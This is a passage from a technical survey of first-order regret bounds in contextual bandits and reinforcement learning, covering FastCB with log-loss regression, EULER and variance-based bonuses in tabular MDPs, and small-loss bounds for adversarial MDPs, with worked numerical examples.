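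A learner can avoid weighting policies by predicting the losses. Foster and Krishnamurthy use a class of functions f(x, a) that each predict the expected loss of action a in context x. Unlike MYGA, their method requires realisability, which means that some function f* in the class gives the true expected loss for every context and action. The best policy then picks the action with the smallest f*(x, a). An adversary may choose the contexts, but each loss must be drawn at random with mean f*(x, a).

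This approach uses a regression oracle, which is any algorithm that predicts the next loss from past observations, instead of an optimisation oracle over policies. Foster and Rakhlin's *Beyond UCB* (2020) had already introduced an algorithm of this kind, SquareCB, which measures prediction error by the square loss and achieves the best worst-case rate. Foster and Krishnamurthy prove that least squares can fail to achieve the first-order rate even in an easier problem without exploration. In that problem, the learner sees the losses of all actions in a fixed dataset, fits a function to them and then always picks the action with the smallest predicted loss.

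Their counterexample has two contexts and two actions, and a simplified version shows the mechanism. Suppose the dataset has a million rounds.

- In the common context, action 1 never loses and action 2 always loses 0.000125.
- The rare context appears in one round in a million on average. There, a fair coin sets the loss of action 1 to 0 or 1, and action 2 always loses 0.5.

The class contains only the true function and one false function. They agree about action 2 but differ about action 1. With a probability of about 18 per cent, the rare context appears exactly once in the data and action 1 happens to lose nothing in that round. The two functions then compare as follows, where the last two rows add up the errors for action 1 over the whole dataset:

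| | True function | False function |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction for action 1, common context | 0 | 0.00025 |
| Prediction for action 1, rare context | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total squared error | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| Total log loss | 0.69 | 250 |

Least squares picks the false function, which ranks action 2 above action 1 in the common context. Over the next million rounds, the resulting policy has an expected loss of about 125.5, compared with 0.5 for the best policy. A first-order bound would allow regret of only about 2, ignoring constants.

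In the original version, action 1 also loses occasionally in the common context. Foster and Krishnamurthy prove that for any dataset size n > 10⁸ rounds, there is a problem of this kind in which the best policy's mean loss is of order 1/n but, with probability at least 1/10, the least-squares policy's mean loss is at least 1/(32√n) higher.

The cause is heteroscedastic noise, whose variance differs between contexts. In the simplified example, the loss of action 1 has variance 1/4 in the rare context and 0 in the common one. Least squares gives every squared error the same weight, so one very noisy observation outweighs almost a million exact ones. The error of least squares depends on the largest variance in any context. A first-order bound needs an error that depends on the average variance of the best policy's loss, which is at most that policy's mean loss.

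A learner that knew the variances could divide each squared error by the variance in that context. Log loss has a similar effect without this knowledge. For a prediction ŷ and an outcome y between 0 and 1, it is

y·ln(1/ŷ) + (1 − y)·ln(1/(1 − ŷ)).

If the true mean is μ and the prediction is off by a small amount δ, the expected log loss rises by about δ²/(2μ(1 − μ)). Here μ(1 − μ) is the largest variance that an outcome between 0 and 1 with mean μ can have. The same error therefore raises the log loss more when the mean is close to 0, where the variance has to be small. The false function in the table is off by only 0.00025, but the error is on an action that never incurs a loss, and it adds 250 to the log loss over a million rounds.

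### From log loss to a bound in √L*

The link between prediction error and regret is a quantity called triangular discrimination. For two numbers p and q between 0 and 1 it is

(p − q)²/(p + q).

Predicting 0.03 when the truth is 0.01 gives 0.01, and predicting 0.51 when the truth is 0.49 gives 0.0004. The absolute error is 0.02 in both cases, but it counts 25 times as much near zero.

Log loss controls this quantity. If the true mean is p, predicting q instead of p raises the expected log loss by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between coin flips with biases p and q. As a function of p, this divergence and its first derivative are zero at p = q. Its second derivative at any point z between p and q is 1/z + 1/(1 − z), which is at least 1/(p + q). By Taylor's theorem, the divergence is at least half of (p − q)²/(p + q), and therefore

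triangular discrimination ≤ 2 × expected excess log loss.

If the denominator were q instead of p + q, the expression would be the χ²-divergence, for which Foster and Krishnamurthy note that the inequality goes in the wrong direction.

Now let f be the fitted function, and let its policy pick the action with the smallest predicted loss. Write λ for the mean loss of this policy per round and α for that of the best policy. The fitted policy can be worse only because f is wrong about the action that it picks or about the action that the best policy picks, so λ − α is at most the sum of the average absolute errors along the two policies. For either policy, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

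E|f − f*| ≤ √(E[f + f*]) · √(E[(f − f*)²/(f + f*)]).

The second factor is at most √D, where D is the expected triangular discrimination between f and f*, added up over all actions. The first factor contains the predicted plus the true mean loss of the policy, which is small if the policy rarely loses and the predictions are accurate. The bound on λ − α is then of order √((λ + α)·D) + D, and the self-bounding step removes λ:

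λ − α ≤ 8·√(α·D) + 17·D.

If the class has N functions and the learner minimises log loss on n rounds, D is of order A·(log N)/n, apart from a logarithmic factor in A. Over n rounds, this gives a first-order bound of order √(A·L*·log N) + A·log N. The same argument with square loss uses the inequality E|f − f*| ≤ √(E[(f − f*)²]). The squared error can be as large as order 1/n even when the best policy incurs almost no loss, so its square root gives only the worst-case rate of 1/√n.

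### FastCB

A bandit learner also has to decide how often to try actions that look worse. Foster and Krishnamurthy call their algorithm FastCB. In each round, the regression oracle predicts a loss ŷ(a) for every action. Let b be the action with the smallest prediction. FastCB plays every other action a with probability

p(a) = ŷ(b) / (A·ŷ(b) + γ·(ŷ(a) − ŷ(b)))

and gives the remaining probability to b. The parameter γ sets how strongly the learner favours the better prediction. SquareCB uses a simpler rule called inverse gap weighting:

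p(a) = 1 / (A + γ·(ŷ(a) − ŷ(b))).

If we divide the numerator and denominator of FastCB's rule by the best predicted loss, ŷ(b), we get SquareCB's rule, except that FastCB divides the gap between the predictions by ŷ(b), while SquareCB uses the absolute gap.

When two actions have predicted losses of 0.01 and 0.11 and γ = 100, SquareCB plays the worse action with probability 1/(2 + 10) = 1/12, or about 8 per cent. FastCB plays it with probability 0.01/(0.02 + 10), or about 0.1 per cent. If the predictions are right and stay the same for a million rounds, exploration adds about 8,300 to SquareCB's loss and about 100 to FastCB's, while the best action's total loss is 10,000. With predictions of 0.40 and 0.50, the gap is the same, so SquareCB's probability does not change, but FastCB's rises to 3.7 per cent.

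Exploring so rarely is risky if the predictions are wrong. Suppose that the second action actually never loses, so that the learner loses 0.01 more than necessary in nearly every round. It tries the second action only once in about 1,000 rounds. Each time it does, the prediction of 0.11 adds 0.117 to the oracle's excess log loss, since the true function would have had no log loss. For a class of 1,000 functions, a good oracle's total excess log loss is at most ln 1,000, or about 6.9. The wrong prediction can therefore persist for about 59,000 rounds in expectation, adding about 590 to the learner's regret.

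The general proof balances these two costs in every round. If γ is at least 2A, then whatever the true means are, the learner's expected regret in the round is at most

(5A/γ) × (its expected loss) + 7γ × (the expected triangular discrimination for the action it plays).

The first term covers exploration. For SquareCB, the corresponding term is of order A/γ in every round, even if the learner loses nothing. Let G be an upper bound on the oracle's total log loss minus that of the best function in the class. Adding up the rounds and replacing triangular discrimination with log loss gives

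L − L* ≤ (5A/γ)·L + 14γ·G.

This has the same form as Hedge's inequality under full information. Setting γ to the larger of √(A·L*/(3G)) and 10A yields the main theorem:

expected regret ≤ 40·√(A·L*·G) + 600·A·G.

For a class of N functions, an algorithm by Vovk has G ≤ log N, so FastCB's rate is MYGA's without the log T factor. Apart from the oracle's work, FastCB needs only about A operations per round. A learner that does not know L* can set γ with the doubling trick.

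The theorem's constants are too large for its bound to be of much use at ordinary problem sizes. With A = 10, N = 1,000 and L* = 1,000, the two terms are about 10,500 and 41,400. For the same A and N, the regret bound falls below L* only when L* exceeds about 184,000.

The theorem also covers infinite classes. For linear functions of d features, G is of order d·log T, so regret is of order √(A·d·L*) up to logarithms. If the number of features is unlimited and only the length of the weight vector is bounded, G grows with √T, and regret is of order

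√(A·L*)·T^(1/4) + A·√T,

up to logarithms. For A = 10, T = 1,000,000 and L* = 100, this is about 11,000, compared with a worst-case rate of √A·T^(3/4) = 100,000. It still grows with T when L* is small. Foster and Krishnamurthy show that this cannot be avoided, by adapting a lower bound from Srebro and colleagues. Predicting the whole distribution of losses instead of only their mean can give second-order bounds as well.

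### The benchmark experiments

Foster and Krishnamurthy tested FastCB on 516 classification datasets from a standard collection for contextual bandits. In each round, the learner saw an example and chose a label. Its loss was 0 if the label was correct and 1 otherwise, and it never learned the correct label after a mistake. They compared three algorithms:

- SquareCB with a linear model and square loss, which was the strongest non-adaptive method in earlier tests
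- SquareCB with a logistic model and log loss
- FastCB with the same logistic model and log loss

The score for each pair of algorithms was the number of datasets on which the first had a significantly lower average loss than the second, minus the number on which it had a significantly higher one. Scores were computed once with all settings tuned separately for each dataset, and once with every setting fixed except the oracle's learning rate, which varied between datasets.

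| Comparison | Net wins, tuned | Net wins, fixed |
|---|---|---|
| SquareCB with log loss over SquareCB with square loss | 55 | 54 |
| FastCB over SquareCB with square loss | 66 | 64 |
| FastCB over SquareCB with log loss | 11 | 3 |

Most of the improvement came from changing the loss. Switching SquareCB to log loss gave 55 net wins over the original version, and FastCB, which also changes the sampling rule, had 66, so by this count log loss accounts for about five-sixths of the gain. However, the experiment does not fully isolate the effect of the loss, because the model also changed from linear to logistic. A logistic model always predicts a number between 0 and 1, which may have helped by itself.

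The evidence for the new sampling rule is weaker. With tuned settings, FastCB and the log-loss version of SquareCB differed significantly on only 17 datasets, and FastCB won on 14 of them. On 12 of those 14, the best loss rate was at most 0.2, which fits the theory, since the rule is designed for small losses. But the tuned results use the best settings for each dataset, which a learner in practice would not know beforehand. With fixed settings, the advantage shrank to three datasets. Foster and Krishnamurthy suggest that FastCB's larger constants may explain why it does not always win.

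They also compared FastCB with RegCB and AdaCB, two adaptive algorithms that had done best on the same collection. FastCB had 12 and 18 net wins over them. SquareCB also beat both once it was given log loss, by 6 and 8 net wins. RegCB and AdaCB still used square loss; it was unclear how to compute the confidence sets they need with a logistic model. This comparison is therefore again better evidence about the loss than about how the algorithms explore.

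### Is the 2017 question settled?

FastCB is the first efficient algorithm with a first-order bound for contextual bandits. Its √L* rate is better than the L*^(2/3) that Agarwal and colleagues asked for in 2017, but they asked about algorithms that use an oracle for cost-sensitive classification, which finds the best policy for a list of contexts and losses. FastCB uses a regression oracle instead, so it does not formally solve the original problem, as Foster and Krishnamurthy acknowledge.

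They argue that regression is the better basis. Finding the best policy can be computationally intractable even for simple classes in which regression is easy, and regression-based algorithms have been faster and more accurate in experiments. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) likewise describes regression as a way to avoid the hardness of classification, and identifies log-loss regression as the way to get first-order guarantees.

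The argument for pursuing the original question is that regression-based guarantees depend on realisability. If no function in the class predicts the losses correctly, the FastCB theorem does not apply, even though one of the policies may still be very good. For example, a policy that recommends umbrellas on cloudy days can be close to optimal even without a correct model of umbrella sales. An algorithm with a classification oracle could compete with that policy directly. *Beyond UCB* notes that such algorithms "require few assumptions on the distribution".

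Two papers from autumn 2026 made progress with classification oracles, but only on worst-case bounds. Both assume that contexts are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, while an adversary chooses the losses. *Oracle-Efficient Online Classification with Stochastic Inputs and Adversarial Outputs* (Buzaglo and Hazan, 2026) obtains regret of order (A·T)^(2/3)·(log N)^(1/3), up to logarithms, without extra samples of contexts. Its method relies on uniform exploration, so the learner keeps incurring loss from random actions even if the best policy has zero loss.

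Banihashem and Hajiaghayi's *Near-Optimal Regret for Oracle-Efficient Adversarial Contextual Bandits* (2026) achieves the optimal worst-case rate of √(A·T·log N), up to logarithms, if the learner can draw extra contexts from the distribution. The algorithm adds random noise to each policy's score at a sample of these contexts and chooses the policy with the best total. It adjusts the amount of noise for each context and action by solving a convex optimisation problem based on past observations. The proof allows an error of about √(A·(log N)/T) in every round, again ignoring logarithms, even when the learner loses nothing in that round. A first-order proof would need an error that shrinks with the learner's loss.

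The second question from 2017 therefore still appears to be open in December 2026, though the new √T bound answers part of it. If we ignore A, log N and other logarithms, √T is smaller than L*^(2/3) whenever L* exceeds T^(3/4), so in that range an efficient algorithm already meets the 2017 target under the assumptions of Banihashem and Hajiaghayi. For a million rounds, the question remains open when the best policy's total loss is below about 31,600.

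## How do first-order bounds work in reinforcement learning with few states?

In a Markov decision process (MDP), unlike in a contextual bandit, an action may be worth taking only because of the state it leads to. The simplest case is a tabular MDP, which has few enough states for the learner to keep separate statistics for each. The learner does not know the transition probabilities, which may differ between steps of an episode but are the same in every episode. The learner would need other methods if an adversary could change the losses between episodes.

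Suppose an MDP has S = 20 states, A = 5 actions and H = 10 steps, and its only reward is 1 for reaching a goal state. To get there, the learner has to pass two gates. Each gate opens with probability 0.1 if the learner takes the right action. If a gate stays shut, the learner is stuck and earns nothing for the rest of the episode. The best policy reaches the goal in 1 per cent of episodes, so V* = 0.01.

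The best possible worst-case bound for tabular MDPs is of order √(S·A·H³·T). After 100 million episodes this is about 3.2 million, ignoring constants and logarithms. Even a learner that never reached the goal would have a regret of only T·V* = 1 million, so the bound is uninformative at that point. It drops below T·V* only after a billion episodes. The first-order bound, √(S·A·H²·T·V*), is about 100,000 after 100 million episodes. It equals T·V* after one million episodes, when both are 10,000, so it becomes informative a thousand times sooner than the worst-case bound.

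### Optimism and exploration bonuses

If the learner knew the transition probabilities P, it could find the best policy by working backwards from the last step. The value of action a in state s is its immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a)·V(s′),

where the sum runs over all states s′ and V(s′) is the value of the best action in s′ at the following step. A learner that does not know P can use the frequencies it has observed. However, if a good action does badly in its first few trials, the learner may never try it again.

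Optimistic algorithms avoid this by adding a bonus to every estimate, large enough that the sum is very unlikely to fall below the true value. The learner then follows the policy with the highest estimated value. Since the estimate for the starting state is at least V*, the regret in an episode is at most the amount by which this estimate exceeds the true value of the learner's policy. The learner can therefore have large regret only if its estimate is far too high. In that case, its policy leads it to states and actions it knows little about, and the new data reduce their bonuses.

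The regret bound depends on how fast the bonuses shrink. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the fact that the next state's value lies between 0 and H. After n visits to a state and action, it requires a bonus of about H/√n. Bernstein's inequality also uses the variance σ² of the next state's value, which reduces the bonus to about

σ/√n + H/n.

In the example, the right action at the first gate leads with probability 0.1 to a state worth 0.1, and otherwise to a dead end worth nothing. The standard deviation σ is therefore 0.03. After 10,000 visits, the Hoeffding bonus is still 0.1, so a learner could rate a worthless action ten times as high as the best one. The Bernstein bonus is about 0.0013, which is small enough for the learner to tell the two actions apart.

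### Adding up the variances

The first-order bound follows from adding up the Bernstein bonuses over all T episodes. In outline, and ignoring constants and logarithms, regret is at most

Σ (σ/√n + H/n),

where the sum runs over every step of every episode and n is the number of earlier visits to the same state and action at the same step. There are S·A·H combinations of state, action and step. As the visits to one combination accumulate, its 1/n terms add up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows only logarithmically. The sum of 1/n over all steps is therefore about S·A·H, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

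Σ σ/√n ≤ √(Σ 1/n)·√(Σ σ²) ≈ √(S·A·H·Σσ²).

To bound the sum of the variances, let G be the return, meaning the total reward in an episode, and let V now stand for the value of the learner's own policy. At each step the learner lands in a state that may be better or worse than expected. The surprise is

V(next state) − the expected value of V(next state).

If the rewards are not random, the surprises in an episode add up to G minus its mean. Each surprise has mean zero whatever happened before it, so the surprises are uncorrelated and their variances add. The expected sum of σ² over an episode therefore equals the variance of G, which is a form of the law of total variance.

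In the two-gate example, σ² at the first gate is 0.03² = 0.0009. At the second gate, the next state is worth 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, so σ² is 0.09. The best policy reaches the second gate in only a tenth of the episodes, so the expected sum of σ² over an episode is 0.0009 + 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.0099. The variance of the return is also 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, because the return is 1 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise.

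Since G lies between 0 and H,

Var(G) ≤ E[G²] ≤ H·E[G] ≤ H·V*.

Over T episodes, the variances add up to at most T·H·V*, and regret is of order

√(S·A·H·T·H·V*) = √(S·A·H²·T·V*).

Using Var(G) ≤ H² instead gives the worst-case bound. This argument does not need the self-bounding step because no policy has an expected return above V*.

Without the law of total variance, the regret bound would still depend on V* and so be first-order, but it would be larger by a factor of √H. The expected variance at any single step is at most H·V*, so summing this limit over H steps would give regret of order √(S·A·H³·T·V*).

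The variance at the second gate is nine times V*, but this is harmless because the learner rarely reaches that gate. Wagenmaker and colleagues point out that a later state's value can be far above V*, so the noise in the learner's data varies greatly between states. A tabular learner can deal with this by giving each state its own bonus, which is impossible when there are too many states to treat separately.

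### EULER

A real learner knows neither the transition probabilities nor the values of the next states, so it has to estimate σ too. If its estimate is too low, the bonus may be too small to guarantee optimism. *Tighter Problem-Dependent Regret Bounds in Reinforcement Learning without Domain Knowledge* (Zanette and Brunskill, 2019) solved this problem with an algorithm called EULER. It keeps an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of every state's value and adds a correction to the Bernstein bonus. The correction is proportional to the typical gap between the two estimates at the next state, divided by √n. The gap shrinks at a rate of about 1/√n, so the correction shrinks at about 1/n and adds only a lower-order term to the regret.

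Zanette and Brunskill assume that the transition probabilities are the same at every step, which leaves only S·A combinations to learn. They prove two bounds, and EULER satisfies both without knowing the quantities in them:

- √(Q*·S·A·H·T), where Q* is the largest variance of the immediate reward plus the next state's optimal value, over all states, actions and steps
- M·√(S·A·T), where M is the largest return that any policy could ever collect in one episode

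In a deterministic MDP, Q* = 0 and regret grows only logarithmically with T. In a standard hard problem, the learner must move right along a chain of N states for all N steps of an episode to earn the reward, and simple random exploration can take exponentially long to find that reward. Q* is at most about 1/N in this problem, so EULER's leading term is √(N·A·T), compared with √(N³·A·T) in the worst case. The bound in M shows that EULER's leading term does not grow with the length of the episode if the total reward in an episode is at most 1, which partly answers an open question that Jiang and Agarwal posed in 2018.

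Neither bound contains V*. In the two-gate example, Q* = 0.09 and M = 1, so the leading terms after 100 million episodes are about 95,000 and 100,000. If the first gate opened with probability 0.001 instead of 0.1, V* would fall to 0.0001, but neither bound would change, because Q* is a maximum over all states, including those the learner rarely visits, and M depends on the best possible outcome, however unlikely.

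### Policies for reaching rare states

Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, modified the analysis of EULER to obtain a bound in V*. They study a learner that explores an MDP before it receives any reward function, and then has to compute a near-optimal policy for any reward function it is given, without collecting more data. To gather enough data about every part of the MDP, the learner first needs policies that reach each state as often as possible.

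For each state and step, the algorithm therefore sets up an artificial problem, with a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and no other reward, and runs EULER on it. V* is then the highest probability with which any policy reaches the state at that step. Since the return is either 0 or 1, E[G²] equals E[G], which is at most V*. This replaces M² in EULER's bound with a multiple of V*. If transitions may differ between steps, regret is of order

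√(S·A·H·T·V*) + S²·A·H⁴.

Suppose the best policy reaches some state with probability δ, and the learner wants policies that reach it at least half as often on average. With the bound in V*, the number of episodes needed grows as 1/δ, whereas it would grow as 1/δ² if the bound's leading term did not shrink with V*. For S = 20 and H = 10, however, the lower-order term is so large that this improvement matters only if δ is below about 1/20,000. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (2025) still uses EULER to find policies that maximise the probability of reaching a given state.

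Jin and colleagues prove their bound only for rewards that are non-zero at a single state and step. Wagenmaker and colleagues note that the analysis extends to arbitrary reward functions, with extra factors of H. This agrees with the outline above, where allowing returns of up to H instead of 1 adds a factor of √H.

The lower-order term is a bigger obstacle. With S = 20, A = 5 and H = 10, it is 20 million, while T·V* is only one million after 100 million episodes. The leading term is then about 32,000, but its small size is of little use because the lower-order term is so much larger. The whole bound drops below T·V* only after about two billion episodes, later than the worst-case expression √(S·A·H³·T) does.

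### Removing the burn-in

Many earlier algorithms whose leading terms are optimal in the worst case have a similar problem. UCBVI, introduced by Azar and colleagues in 2017, was the first to match the worst-case lower bound for large T. Zhang and colleagues calculate that its guarantee is optimal only after about S³·A·H³ episodes, or 40 million in the example. They call this the burn-in cost and show how to remove it.

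The burn-in arises because the learner uses the same data to estimate the transition probabilities and the values of the next states. The errors in the two estimates are therefore correlated, so standard inequalities for averages do not apply. Most earlier proofs replace the estimated values with the true optimal values, which are fixed, and bound the difference separately. This difference is small only once the learner has good estimates.

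Zhang and colleagues modify an algorithm called Monotonic Value Propagation. It updates its transition estimate for a state, action and step only when the number of visits reaches a power of two, and it uses only the data collected since the previous update. Over T episodes, each estimate is updated at most about log₂ T times.

If the schedule of updates were fixed in advance, the transition estimates for one step would be independent of the value estimates for the next, because those value estimates depend only on data from later steps. The real schedule depends on the data, but the number of possible schedules is limited. The proof establishes its inequality for all of them at once, which adds a factor that depends on the logarithm of their number. That logarithm is S·A·H, apart from logarithmic factors. If the learner updated its estimates after every episode, there would be too many schedules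 for the argument to work.

The proof also has to replace the exact law of total variance, because the bonuses use estimated values. Let X be the sum of σ² over all steps and episodes, measured with the optimistic estimates. Up to constants, logarithms and smaller terms, Zhang and colleagues prove that

X ≤ H·(T·V* + total bonuses + total estimation error).

The two totals are themselves at most of order √(S·A·H·X) + S·A·H². X therefore appears on both sides, as regret does in the self-bounding step, and solving for it gives X of order H·T·V* + S·A·H³. The regret bound is then

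√(S·A·H²·T·V*) + S·A·H².

For rewards, the final theorem has no additive term because there are only two cases. If T·V* is less than S·A·H², the trivial bound T·V* is smaller than the leading term. Otherwise, the leading term is at least S·A·H². In the example, S·A·H² is 10,000, and the leading term and the trivial bound both equal 10,000 at one million episodes.

These numbers leave out a logarithmic factor in the theorem's bound, the fifth power of log(S·A·H·T), which is about ten million for T = 100 million. Including it, the bound drops below T·V* in the example only after about 10²⁴ episodes. The algorithm's bonuses are also large. For a failure probability of 1 per cent, the part that shrinks as H/n is about 34,000/n, so the learner would have to try an action about 3.4 million times at the same state and step before this part fell below V*. The theorem therefore establishes how regret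 scales with S, A, H, T and V*, but its constants can't be used to estimate a learner's regret in practice.

### Why rare rewards are still hard

A simple construction proves that the rate in V* is optimal up to logarithmic factors. Zhang and colleagues start with an MDP in which every learner has worst-case regret and the best policy earns about H per episode. They then add a random event at the start of each episode that sends the learner to this hard MDP with probability p and to a branch with no rewards otherwise. The learner's actions don't affect this event.

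The optimal value is now about p·H, and the learner can make costly mistakes in only about p·T episodes. But these are also the only episodes in which it can learn anything useful. Its regret is therefore of the same order as the worst-case regret over p·T episodes:

√(S·A·H³·p·T) = √(S·A·H²·T·V*),

or p·H·T if that is smaller. For V* = 0.01 and H = 10, p is 0.001. Of 100 million episodes, about 100,000 enter the hard MDP, and √(S·A·H³·100,000) is 100,000, the same as the upper bound without constants and logarithms.

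This lower bound requires returns as large as H. In the two-gate example, the return never exceeds 1, and a learner that knew this could do better. If it multiplied all rewards by H = 10, the optimal value would rise to 0.1 and the return would still be at most H. The first-order bound on the scaled problem is about 316,000, or about 32,000 in the original units, which is the leading term that Jin and colleagues obtain for a single reward of 1.

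### Bounds in costs and variances

If the learner pays costs instead of earning rewards, the same algorithm applies with costs as negative rewards, but the analysis changes in one respect. The variance of an episode's total cost is at most H times the expected cost of the learner's policy. This can be much larger than c*, the optimal policy's expected cost, so regret appears under the square root and the proof needs the self-bounding step after all. Zhang and colleagues obtain regret of order

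√(S·A·H²·T·c*) + S·A·H²,

or T·(H − c*) if that is smaller. The additive term remains because a small c*, unlike a small V*, does not limit regret. The next table compares the two versions for S = 20, A = 5, H = 10 and V* or c* equal to 0.01, again without constants and logarithms. "Maximum" is the trivial bound.

| Episodes | Worst-case bound | Rewards: maximum | Rewards: √(SAH²TV*) | Costs: maximum | Costs: √(SAH²Tc*) + SAH² |
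|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 thousand | 32,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 99,900 | 11,000 |
| 1 million | 316,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 9.99 million | 20,000 |
| 100 million | 3.2 million | 1 million | 100,000 | 999 million | 110,000 |
| 10 billion | 32 million | 100 million | 1 million | 99.9 billion | 1.01 million |

After 10,000 episodes, the first-order bound for rewards is still ten times the maximum possible regret, while the first-order bound for costs is about a ninth of that maximum and a third of the worst-case bound.

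The third of these theorems replaces V* or c* with a variance. Its regret bound is of order

√(S·A·H·T·var) + S·A·H²,

where var is the smaller of two quantities. One is the largest variance of the return under any policy and starting state. The other is the largest expected sum, over the steps of an episode, of the variances of the immediate reward and of the next state's optimal value. If the MDP is deterministic, var is zero and only S·A·H² remains. Zhang and colleagues prove that this term is necessary too, with a deterministic MDP in which any learner has to visit about half of the S·A·H combinations of state, action and step to find a near-optimal policy.

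If every episode starts in the same state, this bound is at least as good as the first-order bound for rewards, apart from the additive term, because every policy's return has a variance of at most H·V*. In the two-gate example, var is 0.0099 and the bound after 100 million episodes is about 41,000, compared with 100,000 for the bound in V*. The algorithm achieves this without taking the upper limit of 1 on returns as an input.

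For costs, the variance bound can be much worse than the first-order bound, because var is a maximum over all policies, including bad ones. Suppose one action at the start of an episode leads to no costs, while another leads to a cost of either 0 or H with equal probability. The optimal cost c* is zero, so the first-order bound stays at S·A·H², up to logarithms, however many episodes follow. But var is H²/4, so the variance bound grows as √(S·A·H³·T), the same rate as in the worst case.

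## What if losses change arbitrarily from episode to episode?

The optimistic algorithms for tabular MDPs assume that every episode has the same expected rewards or costs. This assumption fails for a delivery firm in a city that resets its road tolls every day. In an adversarial MDP, the transition probabilities stay fixed, but an adversary chooses a new loss ℓₜ(s, a) between 0 and 1 for every state and action in each episode t. Under bandit feedback, the learner sees only the losses along its own path. As with experts, the learner has to randomise. L* is again the expected total loss of the best fixed policy, which is at most HT.

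Papers on this problem usually assume that each state can occur at only one step of the episode. S then counts the states across all steps, so an MDP with 20 states at each of H = 10 steps has S = 200. The examples below use these values and A = 5, and leave out constants and logarithms.

### Occupancy measures

A policy's expected loss is not linear in its action probabilities, because reaching a late state takes several choices whose probabilities multiply. It is linear in the policy's occupancy measure q(s, a), the probability that the policy visits state s and takes action a there during an episode:

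expected loss in episode t = Σ q(s, a)·ℓₜ(s, a).

Suppose that in the starting state, action 1 leads to state x with probability 0.9 and action 2 leads to x with probability 0.2, and that both lead to state y otherwise. A policy that takes each action half the time reaches x with probability 0.55. If the loss is 0.1 in x, 0.7 in y and 0 at the start, the policy's expected loss is 0.55 × 0.1 + 0.45 × 0.7 = 0.37.

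The occupancy measures of all policies form a convex set. A learner that knows the transition probabilities can therefore run FTRL over this set and recover a policy from the chosen measure q by dividing each q(s, a) by the sum of q over all actions in state s. This approach, called global optimisation, turns the MDP into a linear problem with one coordinate for each state-action pair.

With a log barrier, the proof for ordinary bandits still works if the loss estimates use q(s, a) as the probability. The errors in an episode again add up to at most η times the learner's loss, but the penalty has S·A terms instead of A, so the leading term of the regret bound becomes √(S·A·L*·log T).

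In February 2026, Li and colleagues extended this bound by letting the learner predict each loss. If mₜ(s, a) is the prediction, the estimate for a visited pair is

mₜ(s, a) + (ℓₜ(s, a) − mₜ(s, a))/q(s, a),

and for other pairs it is just mₜ(s, a). The error then depends on (ℓₜ − mₜ)² instead of ℓₜ². Predictions start at 1/2, and after each visit the prediction moves a quarter of the way towards the observed loss. A short calculation shows that the total squared prediction error for a pair is at most 4/3 times that of any fixed prediction, plus 4/3.

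This lets one algorithm satisfy several bounds at once. If the fixed prediction is 0, the squared errors add up to at most the learner's loss, which leads to a bound in L*. A fixed prediction of 1 leads to HT − L*. The full bound is

√(S·A·log T·min{L*, HT − L*, Q∞, V₁}) + H·S·A·log T.

The fluctuation Q∞ takes the largest squared difference between the losses and the best fixed baseline at each step, and sums these over all steps and episodes. The path length V₁ sums the absolute change in every pair's loss from one episode to the next. Since V₁ counts all S·A pairs, small changes add up. In the example, if the loss of each of the 1,000 pairs changes by 0.001, then in each episode V₁ grows by 1 and L* by at most 10.

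Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound by using a worst-case problem for the first αT episodes and setting all later losses to zero. L* is then at most αHT, but any learner has regret of order √(H·S·A·αT) on some instance, so no learner can guarantee a better rate than √(S·A·L*). The same construction gives lower bounds of √(S·A·Q∞) and √(H·V₁). The upper bound is therefore optimal in L* and Q∞ up to logarithms. For path length, the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of √(S·A/H), which is 10 in the example.

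### A bandit in every state

Global optimisation requires solving a convex problem over all S·A state-action pairs in every episode. Policy optimisation takes less computation because it keeps a separate distribution over actions in each state and updates it as in a small bandit problem. Widely used methods such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) also update the policy directly.

The performance-difference lemma justifies treating the states separately. Let Qₜ(s, a) be the expected loss from state s to the end of the episode if the learner takes action a and then follows its own policy πₜ. If π* is the best fixed policy and q*(s) is its probability of visiting s, the learner's regret in episode t is

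Σₛ q*(s)·Σₐ (πₜ(a | s) − π*(a | s))·Qₜ(s, a).

Each state's bandit can therefore use Qₜ(s, a) as its loss. But regret weights each state by how often the best policy visits it, while the learner gets data only from its own visits. If the best policy visits a state in half of all episodes and the learner visits it in only one of every thousand, the bandit's error in that state can grow by a factor of 500, the ratio of these two frequencies.

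Luo and colleagues (2021) solved this problem with an exploration bonus. Each state has a local bonus about as large as its bandit's current error. Before updating the policy, the learner subtracts from each estimated loss the bonuses it could collect from that point to the end of the episode. This draws it towards states it has rarely visited. The regret bound then weights the bonuses by how often the learner visits each state, instead of how often the best policy does. The algorithm multiplies future bonuses by 1 + 1/H per step to cover the extra error that the bonuses cause.

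Dann, Wei and Zimmert (2023), in *Best of Both Worlds Policy Optimization*, combined this bonus with a log barrier and obtained a first-order bound for known transitions, with a leading term of √(H²·S·A·L*) up to logarithms. With the log barrier, the bonus can grow as 1/q(s)² in states the learner rarely visits, which would make the updates unstable. To prevent this, the algorithm checks the ratio of learning rate to visiting probability for every state-action pair before each episode. If the largest ratio is too high, it inserts a virtual episode, in which it takes no actions, treats all losses as zero and lowers the learning rate for the pair with that ratio. The number of virtual episodes is at most of order H·S·A·(log T)², so they affect only the lower-order term.

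Policy optimisation has the extra factor of H because its error at each step depends on the square of the total loss from that step to the end of the episode, whereas the error in global optimisation depends only on the loss at that step. The squared total is at most H times the episode's loss, so summing over H steps gives at most H² times the episode's loss.

Li and colleagues give a policy-optimisation version of their bound with the same minimum of four quantities and the same extra factor of H. Its lower-order term is also much larger, at H^(5/2)·S^(3/2)·A instead of H·S·A, which in the example is about 4.5 million instead of 10,000. The leading term overtakes it at L* ≈ 200 million for policy optimisation, compared with L* = 100,000 for global optimisation.

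### High probability and unknown transitions

All these bounds assume known transitions and limit only the expected regret. In *Bias no more*, Lee, Luo and colleagues (2020) proved the first small-loss bound for adversarial MDPs that holds with high probability, and it allows unknown transitions. High-probability regret can be much larger than expected regret. They note that Exp3 has nearly optimal expected regret but suffers regret proportional to T with constant probability.

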